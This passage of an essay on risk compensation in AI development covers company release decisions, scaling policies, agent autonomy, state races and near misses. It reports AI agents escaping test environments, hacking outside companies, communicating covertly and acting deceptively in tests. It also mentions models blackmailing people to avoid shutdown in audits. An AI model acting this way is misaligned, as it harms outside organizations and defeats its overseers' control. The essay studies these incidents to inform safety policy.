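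Players responded much more clearly to their rivals. Their odds of choosing unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if their rival had just chosen it. The evidence that falling behind made players take more risk is weaker, despite the paper's title, because the result depended on which other factors the analysis included. The researchers had planned neither analysis in advance. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would behave without one.

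If companies behave like these players, one developer that took more risk after an alignment breakthrough could lead its rivals to do the same, even if they didn't believe in the breakthrough. But the experiment is a poor guide to how much a company would compensate. Each player saw only one level of risk, so nobody experienced an improvement in safety. The volunteers also spent about 20 minutes on the study, for a bonus of at most £5, and a setback hurt only the player who took the risk. A company has far more at stake and employs people to study the danger, but people outside the company would bear much of the harm from a serious accident.

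### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

One release decision shows how hard it is to identify risk compensation. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability. It let selected organizations use the model to secure their software, as Epoch AI describes in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to the company's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Fable 5 had safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

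Whether the safeguards made the world safer depends on what Anthropic would have released without them. Suppose a general release carries a risk of 10 without safeguards and 3 with them, while a restricted release carries a risk of 1 without safeguards and 0.3 with them. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the answer can vary:

| What Anthropic would have done without safeguards | Risk without safeguards | Expected risk if the type of release stayed the same | Actual risk | Offset share |
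|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 10 | 3 | 3 | 0% |
| Restricted release | 1 | 0.3 | 3 | 386% |

Anthropic held back a similar model in April, which suggests that, without the safeguards, it would have kept this one restricted too. But by June the selected organizations had had two months to fix their software, and rivals may have been close to releasing equally capable models. Anthropic might then have released the model anyway, in which case the safeguards simply made it safer.

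If Anthropic did release the model because of the safeguards, it was compensating for lower risk and using the safeguards as intended, as the utilities did when they hedged against bad weather and then built power plants. The release was a mistake only if its benefits did not justify the added risk or if Anthropic overestimated the safeguards.

People can overestimate how much safeguards reduce harm by looking only at the risk per request. If safeguards stop 95% of harmful requests, but general release leads people to make 20 times as many, just as many will succeed as before (0.05 × 20 = 1).

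### Are developers holding back?

There is now fairly good evidence that at least one leading developer shows some restraint. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, writes that it has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Amodei has an interest in saying so, but a pause in releases is costly and outsiders can check it.

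The pause also suggests that Anthropic could compensate later. If it is withholding models because safety has fallen behind, it would presumably release them given convincing evidence of better alignment.

A company that is cautious about releasing models may still be less cautious when building them. Two researchers at the think tank GovAI said AI companies often run their most powerful models internally with key safeguards switched off (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said it had deliberately not enabled its safeguards in a test during which its AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic's models hacked three companies during tests that lacked the monitoring Anthropic uses on public versions.

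These cases show that a company can be cautious with its customers while taking more risk in its own research, though switching safeguards off can be reasonable when the aim is to find out what a model can do. OpenAI has also shown some restraint in its research. In September 2026 it paused training after agents escaped from a test environment, its second such pause in three months.

### Policies that link capability to safeguards

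In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic restated its promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had originally committed to pausing if it could not put those measures in place in time.

Such a policy works like a bank's risk limit, because each new safeguard makes room for a more capable model.

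Anthropic loosened this commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, lists dangerous capabilities, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. For each, it recommends that every leading developer make a strong argument that catastrophic harm remains unlikely. Anthropic says it can't promise to follow all these recommendations if its competitors don't.

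The policy does promise a delay in one situation. If Anthropic is about to build a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

The policy also lets Anthropic justify going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. If five companies each add 2 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe, each can point out that the other four account for 8 points, even though together they add 10. Decisions that rely heavily on this argument need approval from Anthropic's board and an independent trust, and the company must publicly acknowledge when the overall risk is high.

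Anthropic explains loosening its promise by saying that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones will set the pace. This is a serious argument, but it is about competition. The company didn't give safer models as a reason, so the change is not good evidence of risk compensation.

A company that judges its own models also has some freedom in deciding when it has reached a threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two documents that Anthropic issued in November 2026. In a filing for investors, the company said it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, based on what it expected from future models. In a document dated one day earlier, it said, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true because the first relied on forecasts. Relying on forecasts can make a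 company cautious sooner, but an overly optimistic forecast could delay that caution.

Good results from earlier models can also make new ones look safer. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic cites experience with previous models as one reason to think severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in current ones. It also acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. If the new models differ in an important way, their predecessors' good record could lead the company to underestimate their danger.

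### How far can good results be trusted?

Two Anthropic researchers have drawn different lessons from this record. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at the company, argues that alignment increasingly looks solvable. He relies mainly on automated audits, in which one AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third scores the result. Anthropic's models improved markedly on these audits during 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's also improved. Simple changes to training had large effects, such as nearly eliminating one form of misbehavior that had included blackmailing people to avoid being shut down.

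Evan Hubinger agrees that current models are fairly well aligned, but argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that researchers have not yet met the hardest parts of the problem. People can still read what models do and spot most misbehavior, but future systems may act in ways people can't follow. Developers may also train them to pursue goals in the real world over long periods, which could reward seeking power and hiding it. In 2023, Hubinger estimated a 20 to 25% chance that such training would cause a catastrophic problem, and still considers it the greatest concern.

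Leike and Hubinger disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Like Hubinger, Leike says that aligning systems far more capable than people is an unsolved problem, but he hopes that AI systems about as good as human researchers can help solve it. Hubinger supports that plan but doubts it will be enough. Better audit scores can't settle the dispute, because they measure problems that people already know how to detect.

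The safety gain suggested by these results could therefore be real for today's models but not for their successors. A developer might be right to use the results to justify deploying a slightly better model, but using them to justify building a system much more capable than people would mean relying on protection that nobody has tested.

Competition could also improve alignment. In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, Rinehart (2026) argues that pressure to release new models has given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools, and cites the same audit results. Those results show that models can become more capable and better aligned at the same time, but they don't show that total risk fell. If a new model misbehaves half as often but does three times as much damage each time, expected harm rises by 50%.

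### Proposals to slow development

In November 2026, the heads of both companies proposed limits on AI development. Amodei still rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable, and says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside companies. The laws would also let the government block risky training and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

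OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text.

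These proposals would respond differently to an apparent alignment breakthrough. A fixed waiting period stays the same however safe a model looks, so a company can't reduce that part of the protection. Under Altman and Brockman's plan, better safeguards would allow more capability, and safeguards that only seemed better might too. Their plan does give companies a strong reason to work on safety.

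Pacing AI development would depend heavily on how capabilities are measured. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that measuring how well a model predicts text misses much of what makes it capable and is easy to game. Capital rules had a similar gap in 2008, when American banks took more risk without breaking them.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects on more basic grounds to letting companies proceed once they show that a model is safe. Under such a system, a company has to make a safety case, an argument that convinces outside auditors that its model won't cause harm or escape human control. Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgments with no principled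 basis while under great pressure to let progress continue, and companies might then carry on as dangerously as before with the auditors' approval.

A safety approval can replace other precautions. Homeowners behind accredited levees, for example, no longer have to buy flood insurance. But a weak safety case does more harm than good only if it replaces something stricter. Suppose three of ten new models are dangerous and auditors stop only one. If companies would otherwise have released all ten, the audits reduce dangerous releases from three to two. If companies would otherwise have been cautious enough to release only one dangerous model, approval raises the number to two.

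Westover also compares waiting for a model to look dangerous with driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. The brakes may work less well than the driver expects. Someone could also steal a model that the company has built but decided not to deploy. Westover would rather limit AI research directly, for example by banning researchers from using models less than six months old. This would give developers less opportunity for risk compensation, but it could delay useful safety research that depends on the newest models.

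### Users who give AI agents more freedom

The best measurements of growing trust in AI concern its users. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for permission before each action by default. Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without asking in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. The company saw signs of "a steady accumulation of trust".

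Other explanations are possible. Anthropic notes that people may have been changing a default setting that didn't suit them. Users who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it, which would leave the more trusting ones in the experienced group. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some of them may have been supervising it differently rather than less carefully.

Later figures suggest that many people hardly check the agent at all. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests and that 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The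 decline looks more like fatigue or habit than a decision to accept more risk, though a long run of harmless requests could also make people feel safe.

In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing these requests with an automatic check for most individual and team users. The check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It also lets the agent work alone for longer, and business customers who adopted it produced about 25% more code changes.

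A rough calculation suggests that the extra work offsets only a small part of the safety gain. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check, a fall of 62%. If harm grows in proportion to the amount of work, 25% more work would reduce that fall to 52%, offsetting about 15% of the gain.

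The true share could be higher or lower, because Anthropic didn't assign users to the two systems at random and flagged sessions are not typical. The figures also cover only the first months of use, when people may not yet have trusted the agent with their most important systems. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves, but the testers' performance suggests that many would miss a dangerous command even if they did.

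## How rival states might respond to a reported alignment breakthrough

Governments can also take more risk when AI seems safer, for example by funding larger projects or dropping planned rules. Their rivals can't see this research clearly and may not believe what they hear about its safety. A breakthrough could therefore start a race in five steps:

1. Two rival states hold back from building the most powerful AI, partly because each fears losing control of it.
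2. One of them comes to believe that its researchers have solved alignment.
3. Its fear falls, but it wants to get ahead of its rival as much as before.
4. It speeds up.
5. The other state notices and speeds up too, even if it doubts that anyone has solved alignment.

Suppose State A and State B can each hold back or race. If control of AI is lost, each state would lose 100 points. A state that races alone gains 30 points and its rival loses 30. If both race, neither gets ahead. Each racing project has a 40% chance of losing control, independently of the other.

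Restraint lasts only while each state trusts the other to hold back. If B holds back, A would gain 30 points by racing but lose 40 on average, so it has no reason to race. But if A races, B loses 70 points on average by holding back (30 + 40) and only 64 by joining in, because the chance that at least one of the two projects goes wrong is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64%.

Now suppose A believes that a breakthrough has cut the risk of its own project to 10%. Racing alone is worth 20 points to A, so A will race if it expects to get ahead before B reacts. The danger depends on what B knows and whether the breakthrough is real:

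| Breakthrough | What the states do | True chance of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both hold back | 0% |
| Real and shared | Both race | 19% |
| Real and secret, and B notices nothing | Only A races | 10% |
| Real and secret, but B sees A speed up | Both race | 46% |
| False, and only A believes in it | Both race | 64% |

These numbers are invented, and they exclude any benefits of AI that both states would enjoy. They also depend on the states having held back before the breakthrough. If both had already been racing, a real and shared breakthrough would have cut the danger from 64% to 19%.

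### If the breakthrough is shared

Once both states have the method, each does better by racing, whether or not the other races. A state that races alone gains 20 points. If the other state races, it loses 19 points by racing too and 40 by holding back. Yet both would be better off if they had kept holding back, so they have a reason to agree on a limit, though each would be tempted to break it.

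Sharing looks better in a model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Two states with different research capabilities race to build a dangerous technology. Each chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety work slows a state down, so its performance, k, is its capability minus its safety level. The chance that the first state wins is:

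e^(m × k₁) ÷ (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

Here m is the decisiveness of the race, or how much a small lead matters. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1 and a 73% chance if m is 10. For each state, winning safely is worth 1, a safe win by its rival is worth 1 minus the enmity between them, and a disaster is worth 0.

In an extremely decisive race between states that know each other's capabilities, the one behind cuts its safety until winning would be worth no more to it than losing. The leader can then afford only as much safety as still keeps it in front:

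leader's safety = lead in capability ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

With enmity of 0.9, a lead of 0.45 means a 50% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.09 means a 90% chance.

This result concerns what states know about each other's capabilities, not alignment. In the model, a given level of safety always requires giving up the same amount of performance, so the model can't directly show what happens when alignment becomes easier, but it is simple to extend. If a shared method halved the performance that states had to give up for a given level of safety, the leader's safety would double. The chance of disaster would fall from 50% to zero with the larger lead, and from 90% to 80% with the smaller one. The offset share is zero because the leader still gives up as much performance for safety as before. The extended model still doesn't let states respond by building something more powerful,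 which is the main way they would compensate in the earlier example.

### If the breakthrough is secret

A state can hide a training method more easily than its computing power. State B may therefore see state A speed up without knowing why. If B assumes that A's project is still as dangerous as its own, it joins the race. If B knew that A's method worked but didn't have the method itself, it would do better to hold back, losing 40 points on average instead of 46. A could therefore make a race less likely by proving that its AI is safe.

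But that proof might frighten B more. An AI that reliably obeys A's government could give A a lasting military advantage. If B expected to lose more than 36 points instead of 30 by falling behind, it would race even while trusting A's method completely.

B could also try to stop A's project. "Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, argues that any superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could turn its lead into a permanent advantage. If every major power could do this, none would have much to gain from racing. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defended the proposal later that year in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

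States would have two reasons for such threats. The rival might lose control of its AI, or it might keep control and use the AI to dominate them. An alignment breakthrough weakens the first reason but strengthens the second. Deterrence could therefore keep a state restrained even after it stopped fearing its own AI. In the example, if B could reliably stop A's project before A got ahead, A would gain nothing by racing, however safe it thought the project was.

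This argument is weak because it requires B to know when to act. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) argues that states will find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes. An alignment breakthrough would be especially hard to observe because it might be only an idea and some test results. B could miss it, or attack because of a rumor.

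*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that sabotage would probably slow AI progress rather than stop it for good, and could lead to military escalation. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues that the threats would never settle into a stable pattern, which would make miscalculation more likely. These objections are strong reasons not to count on deterrence, though deterrence might still delay a race.

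Secrecy about capabilities can make a race either safer or more dangerous. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a state that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety if that capability is low, because it is probably behind. When states can see each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart but sharply reduce their safety if they are close. Openness is more dangerous than secrecy only in highly decisive races. In one example with high enmity, openness becomes more dangerous when m, the measure of decisiveness, reaches about 6. At that level, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning.

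Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, which showed the United States that a close rival had got ahead. President Eisenhower, who had not treated speed as a priority, began to do so, and the first American satellite followed within four months. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it.

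### If the breakthrough is false

The worst outcome in the example occurs when A believes in a false breakthrough. A races because it thinks the risk is 10%, and B races because A does, but the true risk is 64%. B's disbelief doesn't help, because holding back would not protect it from A's mistake.

A government might also lie about having made a breakthrough, perhaps to make its rivals give up or to escape international limits. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out long-range missiles like sausages, hoping that the United States would believe it was far behind and make concessions. Instead, the Americans built missiles as fast as they could. When they discovered in 1961 that the boast was false, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 they had more than 1,000.

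Khrushchev bluffed about weapons, but a false claim about alignment could have the same effect by convincing a rival that the state making it was about to build something powerful.

Letting rivals examine the evidence would help expose both mistakes and bluffs, since their scientists have every reason to look for errors. If B's scientists showed A that its true risk was still 40%, A would again lose by racing alone. But a state that opened its methods to inspection might also reveal how to build more capable systems.

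### What restrains governments now?

American officials seem to fear losing the race more than losing control of AI. *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took this view in June. In September he said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away on AI, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026).

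The United States and China have nevertheless begun to discuss the dangers. Presidents Trump and Xi signed nothing at their talks in May (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). In September the two countries agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump said that month that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, and the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

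At their November meeting in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said afterward that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

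Xi has expressed more concern about AI than Trump has. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi called in Shenzhen for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. This is weak evidence that fear is slowing China, because a country that is behind also benefits from limits on the country ahead. Chinese commentators were just as suspicious of the United States, saying that Washington asked for AI talks because it feared China was pulling ahead (Asia Times, 2026).

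Other things do slow AI development in both countries, but an alignment breakthrough would not remove most of them:

| Limit in 2026 | Main reason | Likely effect of an alignment breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| American controls on chip exports to China | Rivalry | None, or tighter controls |
| American states' restrictions on data centers | Electricity costs, water use and noise | Little |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Keeping control of AI | Could weaken the limit |

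The United States tightened its chip controls just before the Shenzhen meeting. If the controls keep China from building larger systems, China can't respond to better alignment by building them, however safe it thinks they would be.

Governments therefore seem to have little fear-based restraint at present for a reported breakthrough to weaken. Companies such as Anthropic, which has paused releases for safety reasons, may have more. Governments could still become more cautious as AI grows more capable or after a serious accident. A false belief that researchers had solved alignment could prevent this, for instance by persuading leaders that the new dialogue was unnecessary. A government's caution also does not always last, as the houses behind levees show.

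### Could a breakthrough lead to an agreement instead?

A state with a working alignment method could offer it to rivals in return for inspections and limits on capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues see a precedent in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries accept inspections and go without nuclear weapons in exchange for help with peaceful nuclear technology. A shared method could also give both sides the same tests for judging whether a system is safe. And if better methods sped up safety research, rivals would give up less by keeping to a safe pace, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

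States also have a selfish reason to share. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race is more dangerous when the eventual loser's tests can cause a disaster too, so each state benefits if its rival is careful. But the nuclear treaty mostly restrains countries that would have been far behind in a nuclear race. The United States and China are much closer to each other in AI, so each has more to gain by breaking an agreement.

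Stafford and colleagues found that rivals may also race regardless of what they believe about alignment, especially if they are very hostile. During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the US government to delay. Calculations showed that this was very unlikely, but Teller and some colleagues remained worried until the first test. The government pressed ahead, partly because it did not know how close Germany was to a bomb. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, it kept taking unnecessary risks even after Germany was clearly going to lose.

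If governments treat AI in the same way, a real alignment breakthrough would make accidents less likely without speeding up the race. It would not protect the losing state from a rival whose AI did exactly what the rival's government wanted.

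## Catastrophes that can happen only once

The scientists who built the atomic bomb could not learn by trial and error whether it would ignite the atmosphere, because nobody would have survived to learn from the failure. Most people in the older cases of risk compensation could learn from their mistakes. A driver who trusts studded tires too much will probably skid a few times before having a serious crash, and can slow down after the first skid.

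Insurers get even better feedback because they see so many accidents. Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 drivers and 5% of them crash each year. It expects 5,000 claims, and chance alone will rarely change the total by more than about 140. If a new device cut the crash rate to 4%, claims would fall by 1,000 and the insurer would notice within a year. If the drivers then began to speed, it would notice that too and could raise their premiums.

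### What a clean record shows

Nobody can count catastrophes this way if the first one ends the count. People can observe only a run of successes, which is weak evidence that a risk is small. If each trial carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, there is still a 12% chance of getting through 20 trials safely (0.9 to the power of 20). Smaller risks are much harder to detect:

| Risk per trial | Chance of 20 safe trials | Safe trials needed before such a record has less than a 5% chance |
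|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

Twenty safe trials are fairly good evidence against a 10% risk per trial, but they barely help distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk. Someone who initially thought those two equally likely should still give the 1% figure a 45% chance of being right.

The trials also have to be alike for a clean record to be good evidence. Twenty safe releases of weak AI systems are little evidence of how dangerous a much stronger one would be. And if a catastrophe would kill everyone, anyone alive to examine the record will find it clean, however high the risk was. Some researchers argue that this makes the record even weaker evidence.

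### Could missing feedback prevent compensation?

If research cut the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 1% to 0.1%, daily life would almost certainly look the same. Under Hedlund's visibility rule, developers might stay as cautious as before, like the lab in Trammell's model that doesn't notice a real gain in safety.

This argument fits drivers better than AI developers. A developer can learn from its researchers' test results that its systems have become safer, without having to feel the difference. A model that follows instructions more reliably is also easier to use, so staff and customers may notice the improvement themselves.

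When people judge safety from tests and claims, without accidents to correct them, their mistakes can persist. Suppose a developer deploys two new systems a year, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. A new method does nothing to reduce this chance, but the developer believes it has cut the chance to 0.1% and starts deploying ten systems a year. It thinks its yearly risk has fallen from 2% to 1%, when it has actually risen to almost 10%. There is still about a 60% chance that five years will pass without a catastrophe, and the developer may well take those years as proof that the method works. A driver who overestimated a car's brakes that badly would probably have had a minor collision long before then.

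A lack of feedback can also preserve excessive fear, because a developer that overestimates the danger and holds back never learns that it could have gone ahead safely. But the two kinds of mistake do not cancel out, because developers that underestimate the danger are more likely to go ahead.

Uncorrected mistakes therefore seem the greater concern for AI. How serious they are depends on whether analysis can replace experience, as it did for the atomic bomb.

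### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller told physicists meeting in Berkeley that a nuclear explosion might make the air so hot that its nitrogen nuclei would fuse. If the fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air to the same temperature, the reaction would spread around the planet. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* describes how Teller raised this worry with other physicists, including Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion who headed the bomb project's theoretical division.

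Bethe doubted the idea from the start. Arthur Compton, another leader of the project, took it more seriously and reportedly thought work on the bomb should stop if there were even a slight chance of such a disaster. Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski at Los Alamos, the project's main laboratory. Bethe recalled in 1991 that Konopinski's calculations settled the question.

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up a version of the argument in August 1946, a year after the first test. It may not match the wartime calculations exactly. It had three main steps:

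1. Exaggerate the energy that fusion would add. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the physicists assumed that they would react whenever they touched at high energy. They also assumed that each reaction would release as much energy as the most powerful of the likely ones.
2. Calculate how fast the hot air would lose energy. Its electrons would give off radiation, most of which would escape because air is transparent to it.
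3. Compare the two rates at each temperature. The reaction can spread only if the air gains energy faster than it loses it.

The air would lose more energy than it gained at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at a little over 100 billion degrees, where the loss would be about 1.6 times the gain.

The first bombs could not come close to creating the conditions in which the safety margin was only a factor of 1.6. The reaction would have to begin in a ball of air about 57 meters in radius to keep enough of its energy from escaping. By the physicists' figures, heating that much air to the dangerous temperature would take the complete fission of more than a million kilograms of material, whereas the first bombs each fissioned about one kilogram. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a passage according to which, even with far larger bombs, the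 electrons would lose further energy to light, which would make a chain reaction in air impossible.

The 1946 report ended with less certainty, calling further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. In 1979, two physicists at another American weapons laboratory calculated that no nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere or the oceans.

Accounts differ on how much risk the project's leaders were willing to accept. The writer Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton, reported in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. Bethe remembered the calculation as showing that ignition was impossible. Bethe's account better fits the surviving report, which compares energy gains with losses and doesn't estimate a probability.

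Any such probability would also have to include the chance of a mistake in the argument. Suppose the risk is one in a million if the argument is sound. If there is a one in 1,000 chance of a serious error, and the risk in that case is one in 100, the total risk is about 11 in a million, nearly all of it from the possible error. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out this problem in 2010. Teller made a related point in an October 1945 letter, writing that the risk had been greater at the first test because the physicists had then relied on "longer extrapolations from known facts".

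The calculation affected the decision to test mainly by removing a reason to stop. The government wanted the bomb because of the war, and if Compton meant what he reportedly said, a less reassuring answer could have ended the work. The physicists went ahead because they believed igniting the atmosphere was practically impossible, and they were right. Some doubt may have remained. James Conant, a senior official who watched the test, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire because the flash was so large and long.

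This is a good example of relying on analysis when learning from accidents is impossible, but AI developers can't easily copy it. The physicists understood the forces involved well enough to make worst-case assumptions about nitrogen and still find a margin of safety. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a highly capable AI system would behave. The physicists also wanted to build the bomb, and because they worked in secret, few outsiders could check their analysis for errors. AI companies that keep their safety evidence private have the same weakness.

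### Near misses that look like successes

Some disasters follow near misses, events that could easily have ended badly but for luck. People often learn the wrong lesson from these near misses. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, narrowly escaped failure or failed. Participants rated managers who had been lucky about the same as those whose missions had simply succeeded, and rated those whose missions had failed significantly lower.

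In a second set of experiments, participants ran a simulated Mars rover whose wheels might fail. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone data on failures but told only some participants about earlier near misses. Those who were told about the near misses chose the riskier option more often.

Lowering one's estimate of a danger after surviving it can be reasonable, as the calculation with 20 trials shows, but this doesn't seem to explain the result. The participants felt safer without necessarily thinking that failure had become less likely. The rover had not become safer either, so their extra risk-taking had no safety gain to offset.

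Newswise describes research in which even specialists in risk and natural disasters, like members of the public, chose less flood insurance if they had experienced a near miss. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes later work by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, who found that people made riskier decisions when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. In *Close encounters*, Dillon explains that a near miss can also make people more likely to prepare or evacuate, depending partly on the kind of near miss.

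NASA's space shuttle program had many near misses. Hot gas had damaged the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on several flights before a seal failed and destroyed Challenger in 1986. Foam had also broken off and struck shuttles many times before it fatally damaged Columbia in 2003. With each safe landing, the damage seemed more acceptable.

The shuttle program lost Challenger on its 25th flight. Two of the program's 135 flights ended in disaster, or about 1.5%. At that rate, there was a 70% chance that the first 24 flights would all be safe, so their success was poor evidence that the shuttle was safe. The experiments show that NASA staff could mistake luck for good management even without pressure to meet launch schedules. They can't prove that NASA's managers made this mistake, because the managers were also under that pressure.

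### AI incidents as warnings

AI developers have had some failures small enough to learn from. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot", but the company had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet and communicating in ways they were not supposed to. In early July, agents caused an outage. Testing resumed after the security team made repairs, and the break-in followed within days.

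The decision to resume testing resembles NASA's decisions to keep flying, but the reason was different. Dillon and Tinsley's participants knew about the near misses and drew the wrong conclusion. The OpenAI leaders who handled the outage did not know how much the agents had been communicating, so they couldn't see what the outage meant.

Developers can also overlook failures entirely. Anthropic began looking for similar incidents only after OpenAI disclosed its own, and reported three on July 30. Its first search, of about 141,000 test transcripts, missed a fourth incident, which had happened in January. The company found it only in August and described it in a September assessment. Also in August, an outside safety evaluation in Britain found that agents using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had taken unauthorized actions online, Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed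 signs of deception during safety tests*.

Both companies became more careful once they understood what had happened. OpenAI delayed training its most advanced models, restricted access to the model most responsible for the break-in and put more computing power into monitoring. It also spoke of slowing capability growth when safeguards needed time to catch up.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defense in these tests. The company paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and paused its riskier training for several weeks. It then added monitoring that can block an escape attempt as it happens. By the end of August, the tests and most of the training had resumed, but some of the riskiest training was still on hold.

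These responses are evidence that developers don't always treat a near miss as a success. They may have found these incidents hard to ignore because the agents had broken into other organizations' systems, and a failure that harmed nobody outside the company might have led to less change. Some of the caution also had other causes. Anthropic had already frozen changes to its training environments for about a month in April, when it found problems in more than 10% of them. The evidence comes mainly from the companies, and most of the changes made testing and training safer without limiting how capable the next models could be. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment again in September, so its first repairs had not fully solved the problem.

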